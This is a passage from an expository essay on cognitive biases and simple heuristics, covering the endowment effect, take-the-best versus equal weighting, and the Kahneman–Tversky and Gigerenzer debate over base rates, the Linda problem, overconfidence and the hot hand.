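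The study also does not show that markets caused the effect. The exposed Hadza encountered new goods, payment for work and Westerners dealing with one another as well, and Apicella and colleagues cannot separate these influences.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest evolutionary claim, that selection gave all humans a fixed tendency to overvalue their possessions. It also weakens the premise that this tendency, the endowment effect, was once useful. Selection can favour a behaviour only if individuals display it. If early humans traded as freely as the isolated Hadza, they did not display the effect and could not have benefited from it.

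The endowment effect could still reflect a mismatch in a looser sense, if older traits produce it only in new conditions, as with atherosclerosis. But those traits would have to be identified, and they cannot be identified from trading rates among the Hadza. People may also learn the effect. Apicella and colleagues mention a theory that it is a reluctance to trade on bad terms, which requires some idea of the going rate and therefore some experience of markets. Long experience may remove the effect, since a study of veteran sports-card traders did not find it among them.

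### Loss aversion in monkeys

The main evidence for an ancient origin comes from other primates. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos reported in 2006 that capuchin monkeys were loss-averse when trading with experimenters, and in 2008 that capuchins showed an endowment effect. If capuchins and humans inherited these tendencies from a common ancestor, the tendencies are far older than the African savannah.

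Apicella and colleagues doubt that the experiments show how monkeys behave in nature, because the experimenters first had to train the animals to trade with tokens, and this training may have produced the effect. Having learned to trade, the capuchins resemble the Hadza near Mangola more than the isolated Hadza. Another possibility is that the effect is ancient but the sharing customs of hunter-gatherers suppress it. That would explain why the monkeys show the effect and the isolated Hadza do not. But if ancestral humans had similar customs, those customs would have suppressed the effect in them too, and it could hardly have helped them.

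Experiments with apes have given mixed results. In one, chimpanzees preferred to keep food they already had but showed the opposite tendency with toys. In another, great apes other than orangutans showed the effect for food but not for tools, and orangutans showed it for neither. In a third, chimpanzees held on to tools only if they could use them immediately to get food. A general aversion to losses should apply to toys as well, so these results look more like a reluctance to let go of food, which is sensible for an animal that cannot be sure of receiving anything in return. The isolated Hadza did not share this reluctance, as they traded biscuits about as readily as lighters.

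### Stories and predictions

Critics often complain that evolutionary explanations are stories made up to fit facts already known. Error management is open to this complaint because it can explain both caution and boldness. Haselton and Nettle begin with two contradictory proverbs, "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained".

The account of approaching sounds shows how easily a theorist can find a danger to fit a result. The bias occurs with tones but not with broadband noise, such as a hiss. Haselton and colleagues take this as a sign of good design, because living things make nearly all tonal sounds. Yet their example of the danger is a falling rock, which makes broadband noise. If the bias had occurred only with noise, they could have explained it just as well by the danger of falling rocks.

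Müller, in *Surviving in an Ambiguous World*, suggests distinguishing the general principle from particular mechanisms. Selection may produce a bias towards false alarms in many different systems, but showing that a given system, such as fear of snakes, is an adaptation requires separate evidence.

Defenders reply that the theory has led researchers to effects they would not otherwise have looked for. If men's overestimation of sexual interest serves reproduction, it should be absent when they judge their sisters, and Haselton and Buss found that it was. If avoiding disabled people is an overcautious defence against infection, it should be stronger in people who feel vulnerable to disease, and Park and colleagues found that such people had fewer disabled friends. Either prediction could have failed. In one study of men's judgments, however, Farris and colleagues found no tendency to overestimate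 sexual interest; the men were simply poor at telling it from friendliness. Haselton and colleagues call this an anomaly, given how many other studies found the bias. That is reasonable, but the theory is testable only if enough such anomalies would count against it.

Even a successful prediction may be weak evidence about the past. A man in a bar today may lose less from a rejection than from a missed opportunity, as his ancestors did, so present incentives could explain his behaviour equally well. Better evidence comes from cases where the consequences of errors have changed, which are also the cases where a mismatch should occur. Haselton and colleagues note that cars are much more likely than snakes to kill people in modern societies, but people do not show the same overcautious response to cars.

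This looks like a response to the dangers our ancestors faced. But the threshold for reacting depends on how disruptive a false alarm is as well as how harmful a miss is, and someone who jumped back from every passing car would struggle to get across town. A fairer comparison would use an old danger and a new one that are equally easy to avoid.

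## How a simple heuristic can fit its environment

If we call a bias a mismatch, we assume that the rule behind it fits some environments better than others. Psychologists who study ecological rationality measure that fit, usually in environments that exist today. According to Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, a heuristic has to fit the structure of an environment. This structure includes how well each cue predicts the outcome, how much the cues overlap, and how much the best cue outweighs the rest.

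Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, stress that a heuristic is neither rational nor irrational in itself. They illustrate this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, who asked people to mount a candle on a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Many didn't realize the box could serve as a shelf, because they saw it as a container. But this habit of seeing objects in terms of their usual function also lets people pick a screwdriver from a toolbox without testing every tool on the screw.

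The idea goes back to Egon Brunswik and Herbert Simon. Brunswik described perception as using cues that reach the senses to infer things that do not, and he judged each cue by how closely it actually correlated with those things. He also wanted experimenters to sample situations from people's normal surroundings, just as they sample people from a population. The objection to the five letters in the availability experiment applies the same principle. Simon argued in 1956 that an organism with limited computing power can manage because properties of its environment let it choose by simpler means. He expected these choices to be good enough, though well short of the best possible.

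Ecological rationality concerns how well a rule fits the environment where somebody uses it, even if that environment is modern, so it is a different claim from the evolutionary one. Todd and Gigerenzer begin with a rule that Breiman and colleagues designed for heart-attack patients. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 in the first 24 hours is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only with an abnormally fast heartbeat. The rule needs at most three yes-or-no answers, yet it classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. Natural selection did not produce this rule, and a researcher needs data on hospital patients, not evidence about the ancestral environment, to show that it fits.

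### Two heuristics and a pair of cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced the take-the-best heuristic in 1996. People can use it to decide which of two options scores higher on something they cannot observe directly. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) uses it to predict which of two American cities has more homeless people. In the paper's data, a cue has the value 1 if it points to more homelessness and 0 if it does not.

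| Cue, most valid first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless people per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

Take-the-best needs an order of cues, which comes from their validity. Cue validity is how often a cue points to the right option when it distinguishes between two options:

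*v* = *R*/(*R* + *W*)

where *R* is the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. Among these four cities, rent control distinguishes four pairs. It correctly points to Los Angeles over Chicago, Los Angeles over New Orleans, and New York over New Orleans, but wrongly to New York over Chicago. Its validity here is 3/4. Over the full set of 50 cities it is 0.90, the highest of the six.

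Someone who uses take-the-best to compare Chicago with New Orleans proceeds as follows:

1. She looks up the most valid cue, rent control. Neither city has it, so she moves on.
2. She looks up the next cue, the vacancy rate. Chicago has a 1 and New Orleans a 0, so she stops searching.
3. She chooses Chicago, which is correct.

She never learns that temperature favours New Orleans. Someone who uses equal weighting, also called tallying, looks up all six cues and adds them. Chicago scores 4 and New Orleans 3, so he chooses Chicago too. He needs to know which way each cue points, but not which cues matter most. Both heuristics fail when comparing Chicago with New York. Chicago has more homeless people, but rent control favours New York, and so does the total, by 5 to 4.

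### Environments that suit each heuristic

Take-the-best is usually compared with a linear model, which multiplies each cue by its own weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are four cues with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. If option A has only the first cue and option B has the other three, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the later cues cannot outweigh the first even together. If the options tie on the first cue, the second likewise outweighs the last two. Weights are noncompensatory when each one is larger than the sum of all those after it. With such weights and cues that are either 0 or 1, take-the-best always makes the same choice as the linear model, provided that it checks the cues from the largest weight to the smallest. If the best possible linear model has noncompensatory weights, no linear model can predict better than take-the-best.

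Equal weighting wrongly chooses B here, by three cues to one. But if the weights are 5, 4, 3 and 2, B scores 9 and A scores 5, so equal weighting is right to choose B and take-the-best is wrong to choose A.

Sometimes the exact weights do not matter. If one option is at least as good on every cue and better on some, any sensible rule chooses it. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, is often enough. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* explains it with two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but when the coins are counted from most to least valuable, the first pile's running total is always higher (6 against 3, 10 against 8, and 12 against 9). Someone who knows only the order of the coins' values can therefore tell that the first pile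 is worth more.

To see why, let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the differences in the number of each coin, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ the coins' values, from highest to lowest. The difference in value between the piles is

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*d*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)(*d*₁ + *d*₂) + *w*₃(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃)

On the right, each running total has a positive multiplier. Here the sum is $1.50 + $0.80 + $0.30, or $2.60. Take-the-best picks the correct pile by comparing dollar coins, and equal weighting picks it by comparing the total number of coins.

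Whether take-the-best is more accurate than equal weighting also depends on the number of cues. Three yes-or-no cues are enough to give each of eight objects a different profile, and in general *N* objects need at least log₂ *N* cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that with no more than log₂ *N* cues, take-the-best is more accurate than equal weighting in most environments of fewer than 1,000 objects. Adding cues helps equal weighting more, because later cues can make up for the mistakes of earlier ones. In an environment that contains every possible fallible cue, equal weighting makes no mistakes.

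In 2013, Şimşek measured how common the favourable structures are in 51 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sport. When every cue was reduced to 0 or 1, cumulative dominance determined the choice in 87 percent of pairs in the average data set. Strictly noncompensatory weights were much rarer, and in 32 of the data sets fewer than 1 percent of the fitted models had them. Yet the first cue that distinguished two options led to the same choice as the whole linear model in 93 percent of pairs, because the combinations of cues that could outweigh it seldom occurred.

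With the original numerical cues, the figures were 58 and 83 percent. Deciding on one cue was then 93.5 percent as accurate as the linear model on average, but only 51 percent as accurate in the worst data set. Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the linear model, so the results show that a one-cue rule can usually match a linear model, but not that a person would learn the right order and direction from experience.

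### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

A heuristic can at best equal the linear model with the best weights. In practice nobody knows the best weights, and anyone who wants to use them has to estimate them from a limited number of past cases. Statisticians describe the resulting errors with the bias-variance trade-off. For squared errors,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

or, in symbols,

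E[(*y* − *ŷ*)²] = (E[*ŷ*] − *r*)² + E[(*ŷ* − E[*ŷ*])²] + σ²

Here *y* is the outcome, *r* is the true average outcome for cases of this kind, and *ŷ* is the prediction, which depends on the sample the learner saw. E means the average over all samples and outcomes. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and *r*. It is a statistical term and does not imply faulty reasoning. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and σ² is noise that no rule can predict. A rule that always predicts 7 has no variance, but its bias is large unless *r* is near 7.

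Suppose a cue raises an outcome by 0.3 when present and lowers it by 0.3 when absent. The outcome otherwise averages zero, with a noise variance of 1. A learner who ignores the cue and always predicts zero has a squared bias of 0.09 and no variance. A learner who estimates the effect from *n* past cases has no bias but a variance of 1/*n*. With 5 cases, the variance is 0.20, so ignoring the cue gives better predictions. With 50 cases, the variance is 0.02, so using the cue is better. The two methods predict equally well at about 11 cases.

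A model with ten cues has to estimate ten such effects, and overlap between cues makes each estimate less stable. When there are few observations per cue, the model fits chance patterns in its sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Even choosing an order for the cues can lead to overfitting. Martignon and Hoffrage took half of a set of 83 German cities and searched for the cue order that best predicted which of two cities was larger. In the other half, that order predicted less accurately than ranking the cues by validity, which ignores the overlap between them.

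Equal weighting requires less learning, since it needs only the direction of each cue. If a cue is right 80 percent of the time when used in the correct direction, a person who has to guess the direction from one example will choose correctly 68 percent of the time, according to a formula in Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples*. After three examples, she will do so 74 percent of the time, already close to the maximum of 80 percent.

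The formula for squared error does not carry over exactly to choices between two options, though a flexible rule still needs more data. In such choices, a poor estimate matters only if it changes which option comes out ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance are multiplied together when every wrong answer counts the same.

### The test on 20 data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the best-known comparison in 1999. Their 20 prediction problems ranged from house prices and professors' salaries to rainfall and school drop-out rates. They fitted each rule to part of a data set and then tested it on the rest. The competitors included multiple regression, the standard way to estimate a linear model, and "minimalist", a version of take-the-best that looks up cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

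| Rule | Cues used, of 7.7 available | Correct when fitting (%) | Correct when predicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69 | 65 |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new ones, while that of take-the-best fell by only four. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect because the rule that used less information predicted the new cases better.

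However, the evaluation favoured the heuristics in some ways. Czerlinski and colleagues reduced numerical cues to 0 or 1 by splitting them at the median, so regression could use whether a house was large or small, but not its actual size. In Şimşek's data sets, the same reduction lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 79 to 74 percent. Czerlinski and colleagues also used regression without regularization, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting. In Şimşek's data, this penalty made little difference on average but improved accuracy by as much as 19 percent in some cases.

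Şimşek and Buckmann later tested similar rules on 63 data sets with the numerical cues intact, training on half the objects and predicting the other half. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, was right 74.7 percent of the time, take-the-best 74.3 percent and equal weighting 72.5 percent. The earlier three-point lead over regression had disappeared, even though this regression was also unregularized. Using a single cue was right 73.4 percent of the time, so simplicity still sacrificed little accuracy. With very few training examples, equal weighting was generally the most accurate method.

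On the original 20 problems, Martignon and Laskey tested a more elaborate method, a Bayesian network that estimates how the cues depend on one another. It predicted more accurately than take-the-best, but by less than three percentage points on average, and it took days of computing time.

### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) concluded from less-is-more effects that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if using them took no time or effort. Parpart, Jones and Love dispute this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. In Bayesian inference, a learner combines the data with a prior, which is what she assumed before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the less the data can change her conclusions.

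Their starting point is ridge regression, a regularized method that chooses the weights *w* to minimize

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖²

where *X* contains the cues and *y* the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalizes large weights. When θ is zero, this is plain regression. A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the learner already knows which way each cue points. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become equal relative to one another. A choice between two options depends only on the relative weights, so the model turns into equal weighting. With a different prior, which suppresses information about how cues overlap, and a rule that follows the strongest signal, the same limit gives take-the-best.

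Models with priors of moderate strength fall between plain regression and each heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested these models on the same 20 data sets, and a moderate prior predicted best in every one, whatever the amount of training data. They conclude that the heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments, and that discarding information is rarely, if ever, the best policy.

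The earlier example shows why. With 5 cases, the learner could use the cue but multiply her estimated effect by 0.31. Her expected error, leaving out the noise, would be about 0.06, compared with 0.09 for ignoring the cue and 0.20 for using the full estimate. With 50 cases, the best multiplier is 0.82, and it again gives a lower expected error than ignoring the cue or using the full estimate.

When Parpart and colleagues gave the models the correct cue directions, plain regression outperformed equal weighting, so part of regression's usual disadvantage in small samples must come from getting the direction of some cues wrong. In a separate analysis of house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100. But the researchers split pairs of houses, rather than individual houses, between training and testing, so the same 22 houses appeared in both.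 This is an easier test than predicting the prices of new houses.

Their argument refutes the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. It is a weaker objection to using heuristics, because the best multiplier depends on the true effect, which the learner does not know. Someone with five past cases can hardly use those cases to work out how much to distrust them. Parpart and colleagues also deliberately set aside limits on computation. Someone with little data and time may still do best with a heuristic whose assumptions are roughly right.

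### Which heuristic people use

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) state their research group's thesis as two claims: simple heuristics work surprisingly well, and people widely use them. The comparisons above support only the first claim. The second is harder to test. When the weights are noncompensatory, a person who uses take-the-best makes the same choices as a person who weighs every cue, so we cannot tell from their choices which rule each one follows. Parpart and colleagues suggest that heuristics may describe people's behaviour well only because they resemble a more sophisticated strategy that people actually use.

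A theory of ecological rationality also has to explain how people come to use the right heuristic, because no rule does well in every environment. Take-the-best fails where several modest cues together outweigh the best one, while equal weighting fails where one cue should settle the matter. If people had to learn the structure of the environment before choosing a heuristic, they would need much of the information the heuristic was supposed to save them from collecting. And if the theory allows any heuristic in any situation, a theorist can explain any judgment, good or bad, by whether the heuristic fitted the environment.

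People may learn from feedback which heuristic to use. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, participants played bank consultants who used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. They judged the first 24 pairs without feedback. After that, one group received feedback that agreed with take-the-best about 90 percent of the time, while another received feedback that agreed equally often with a weighted sum of all the cues. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more frequent in the first group and less frequent in the second. Participants adjusted to the structure of their environment without anyone describing it to them, much as some trained neural networks arrive at these heuristics. Real bank consultants, though, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and they never learn whether a company they turned down would have defaulted.

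Other people make the problem harder, because they can change their behaviour in response to the rule. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple heuristics would therefore fail in competition: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues reply that unpredictable opponents also undermine complex strategies. Game theory's standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which each player's choice is the best response to the others'. A player who follows it can do worse than necessary if her opponent does not. This is a fair reply to the assumption that complexity is safer, but it doesn't show that a given heuristic will catch liars, which depends on whether its cues remain valid once the liars know about them.

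## Whether the biases are errors: the dispute over the standard

A heuristic can fit its environment and still produce answers that break the rules of probability. In 1996, *Psychological Review* published an exchange about whether such answers are errors. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) defended their 25 years of work on biases. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that they had judged people by overly narrow standards.

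Part of the dispute was about what a probability is. Frequentist statisticians define it as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so a single event, such as tonight's match, doesn't have one. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which can be about anything. Gigerenzer argued that the laws of probability are therefore not a general standard for judgments about single events. Kahneman and Tversky thought this far too permissive, because someone who gives a 99 percent chance to an event and also to its opposite has surely made a mistake. They added that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer counted thirteen biases and thought five involved single events.

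Gigerenzer's other objection does not depend on frequentism. Kahneman and Tversky took it as obvious that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer imagined asking which is more likely for a patient already close to death. A sensible person might assume that the question contrasts the coming week with the rest of the year, and answer that the week is more likely. That is a good answer to a different question, so researchers have to find out how people understood a problem before scoring their answers.

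### Whether naming a heuristic explains anything

Kahneman and Tversky explained several biases by representativeness, judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Gigerenzer objected that such labels fit almost any result. A researcher can cite representativeness when people give too little weight to how common something is, and anchoring (starting from a given number and adjusting it too little) when they give it too much. He compared this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing properties.

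Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness can be measured. They gave people a description of a person and a list of occupations or fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how closely the person resembled the stereotype for each, and another by how likely the person was to be in each. The two rankings were nearly identical. Telling participants that such descriptions were poor predictors did not bring the probability ranking closer to how common the fields were.

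That experiment could have come out otherwise, so the label does explain something. But we can't use the label to predict when people will judge by resemblance and when they will anchor on a number. Take-the-best is much more exact, but that doesn't show that people use it. Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, quotes Kahneman's later opinion that the evidence for the psychological reality of Gigerenzer's heuristics is "thin and contested".

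### Base rates and a medical test

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast screening. Among 40-year-old women who attend screening, 1 percent have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. The task is to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

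Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

The answer is about 8 percent. When David Eddy asked 100 physicians a similar question, 95 of them estimated between 70 and 80 percent.

Among 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8 percent.

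Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call these counts natural frequencies because someone who watched cases as they came along would collect them in this form. The counts already include the base rate. The 8 is small because cancer is rare. A doctor who remembers only the 8 and the 95 can still work out the right answer. Percentages rescale each group to 100, which removes the base rate, so the doctor has to put it back in.

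In the main experiment, 60 students each solved 15 problems in two versions. The researchers counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the written working showed a correct method. Sixteen percent of answers passed when the problems used probabilities, compared with 46 percent when they used natural frequencies. A shorter version, which gave the total of positive tests directly, raised these figures to 28 and 50 percent. Physicians also did better with frequencies, reaching the Bayesian answer 46 percent of the time in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

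Later experiments confirmed the improvement but found much lower success rates. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs published a meta-analysis that pooled 20 years of research. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives its averages as 4 percent correct with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many of their own participants converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities before calculating. The researchers attribute this to years of practice with probabilities at school.

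Researchers disagree about why the counts help. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, contrast two explanations. One is that evolution shaped the mind to process frequencies easily. The other is that counts let people work out deliberately how one group sits inside another, here the 8 women inside the 103. Kahneman and Tversky favoured an explanation of the second kind and called the evolutionary one speculative. The basic effect also doesn't require the evolutionary premise, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage themselves show that the calculation takes fewer steps with counts.

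If people evolved to learn from frequencies, they should do well when they see cases one by one. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned after each guess whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, according to Kahneman and Tversky, participants estimated how often each symptom went with each disease as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had said that participants underused the base rates, not that they ignored them, and that a replication by David Shanks found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect. Even on his reading, people who learned from direct experience did not give base rates the full weight that Bayes' rule requires.

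The right standard can also depend on how a case was chosen. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people read descriptions supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and largely disregarded these base rates. This is a mistake only if the draw was random. If an experimenter picks a description because it sounds like an engineer, the base rate is no longer the right starting point. Gigerenzer and colleagues let participants see the random draw, and participants then used the base rates more. But all six informative descriptions still shifted their estimates towards the stereotype.

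For the screening test, the physicians' answer is an error on any reasonable standard. A woman deciding whether to have a biopsy wants to know what proportion of women with her result have cancer, and 75 percent is nearly ten times too high. The error doesn't prove that her doctor can't reason about evidence, since the same doctor may get the answer right when given a table of counts.

### Linda the bank teller

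Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? About 85 percent of people choose the second. This violates the conjunction rule,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

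which holds because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Gigerenzer doubts that people were judging mathematical probability, which is what the conjunction rule applies to. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists "plausible" among the meanings of "probable", and a feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story about Linda. In studies that asked people to paraphrase the problem, between 20 and 50 percent also seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading the options do not overlap, so choosing "feminist bank teller" does not break the rule.

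Kahneman and Tversky avoided the word "probable" by offering bets. Most people preferred to bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller rather than that she is a bank teller, even though the first bet can win only if the second would too. This result addresses the suggestion that people were merely judging plausibility, but not the possibility that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

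As with the medical test, people answer very differently when the question uses counts. Tversky and Kahneman found this themselves with a question about a health survey. When people estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 percent did so, and reversing the order of the questions reduced this to 11 percent. Gigerenzer reports that counts lowered the corresponding share in the Linda problem from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less.

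Gigerenzer and his colleagues had taken such results to show that the fallacy is confined to judgments about single events. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts merely make it easy to notice that one group contains the other. If so, people who see only one of the two questions should still go wrong. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. Students asked only how many were bank tellers typically answered between 13 and 20, while those asked only how many were feminist bank tellers typically answered more than 50. Among students who saw both questions, 64 percent obeyed the rule.

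Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient took both. The comparison is apt. The two groups' typical answers also cannot both be true of the same 1,000 women, so at least one group was inaccurate, even if none of its members were inconsistent.

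In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, agreed to run joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested Hertwig's suspicion that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the bank tellers plus the feminists, which is a larger group than either. He proposed the wordings "and are" and "who are" to prevent this reading. Asking for counts did not by itself remove the conjunction effect with any wording. The effect disappeared with Hertwig's wordings only after the experimenters removed the unrelated items that separated the critical questions. The two men still interpreted the results differently. The need to remove those items fits Kahneman's view that people have to notice the overlap, and the need for clearer wording fits Hertwig's view that some people had misread the question.

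The Linda problem is thus a weaker example of irrationality than its fame suggests. Some of the 85 percent misread the options or judged plausibility instead of probability. But anyone who understood the bets made an error by their own aims if they chose the one that could not win more often than the other.

### Overconfidence and how to choose the questions

In a typical study of confidence, people answer questions with two options, such as which of two cities is larger, and state how sure they are of each answer. When they are 90 percent sure, they may be right only 75 percent of the time. Gigerenzer (1991) objected that comparing confidence in single answers with a success rate across many answers is comparing "apples and oranges". Kahneman and Tversky have the better argument here, because the experimenters had usually told participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy.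 The match also matters to a patient whose surgeon is right only 75 percent of the time when "99 percent sure".

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Suppose a woman has noticed that in 80 percent of pairs, a city with a top football team is larger than a city without one. She uses this cue and says she is 80 percent sure of each answer. If a researcher picks 20 such pairs at random, she will get about 16 right, and her confidence is accurate. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If 10 of the 20 pairs are exceptions to the cue, she will get 10 right and appear overconfident by 30 percentage points.

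Her confidence was correct for the cities she knows about, but the researcher drew the quiz from a different distribution. The quiz differs so much from her experience that it causes a failure she would seldom have elsewhere, whereas the clear-day test did not reveal a failure that the toy network already had.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting tested the idea in 1991 by drawing pairs of German cities at random, and the overconfidence disappeared. Peter Juslin obtained similar results in 1994. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that these questions were fairly easy, and that other researchers had found substantial overconfidence with harder questions chosen at random. Difficulty matters because someone who is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident. But in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed the accumulated studies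 and found a difference in overconfidence between representative and selected questions that difficulty could not explain.

The selection of questions therefore explains much of the overconfidence in quizzes, but it can't explain overconfident recession forecasts or medical diagnoses, where nobody picked the cases to mislead.

People can be overconfident in single answers without overrating themselves in general. In a study by the psychologist May, psychology students got 72 percent of the answers right. Their average confidence in each answer was 81 percent, 9 points too high, but they estimated their overall score at only 63 percent, 9 points too low. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people rely on the evidence that comes to mind, judging a single answer by the arguments for it and a whole test by how hard it was and how they have done before.

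### The hot hand

Basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found no such pattern in players' records. Kahneman and Tversky cited the belief in 1996 as a bias that experience does not correct.

Wilke and Barrett (2009), in *The hot hand phenomenon as a cognitive adaptation to clumped resources*, tested whether the belief in streaks is an adaptation to clumped resources. They asked American students and Shuar people in Ecuador, who hunt and grow crops, to predict hits and misses in computer tasks such as looking for fruit and tossing coins. The computer generated every sequence at random. Both groups expected streaks in every task, though the American students expected them less with coins. Wilke and Barrett concluded that expecting streaks is an evolved default,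 which experience with real randomness can weaken. The agreement between two such different populations supports this, although, as with the foraging game, both could have learned the expectation.

These participants were biased by the standard of probability theory, since the sequences had no streaks beyond those that chance produces. But if hits and misses were equally likely, the bias was harmless by the standard of correct predictions, because every method of guessing an independent 50:50 sequence is right half the time on average.

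For basketball, the researchers' own standard turned out to be wrong. Miller and Sanjurjo showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018) that the usual way of measuring streaks is biased against finding them. The bias appears even with three tosses of a fair coin, when one calculates for each possible sequence the share of heads among the tosses that come straight after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses after a head | Heads among them | Share |
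|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

The six sequences with a share are equally likely, so the average share is

(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42 percent. Yet the coin is fair, and of the 8 tosses after a head in the whole table, 4 are heads. The averages differ because each sequence counts once, however many tosses it contributes. HHH supplies two heads after heads but has no more influence on the average than HTT, which supplies a single tail.

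Gilovich and colleagues had likewise calculated a share for each player and then compared averages. For a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand, the expected share of hits is about 46 percent after three hits in a row and, by symmetry, about 54 percent after three misses. If a player shoots equally well after both, the difference is therefore about 8 percentage points higher than expected by chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, the data from the original shooting experiment supported the hot hand.

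The correction means that psychologists spent three decades citing as a fallacy a belief that was at least partly true, though fans may still think streaks are stronger than they are. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that researchers are themselves biased towards finding biases where there are none, and the hot hand is a good example.

### How much the two sides disagree

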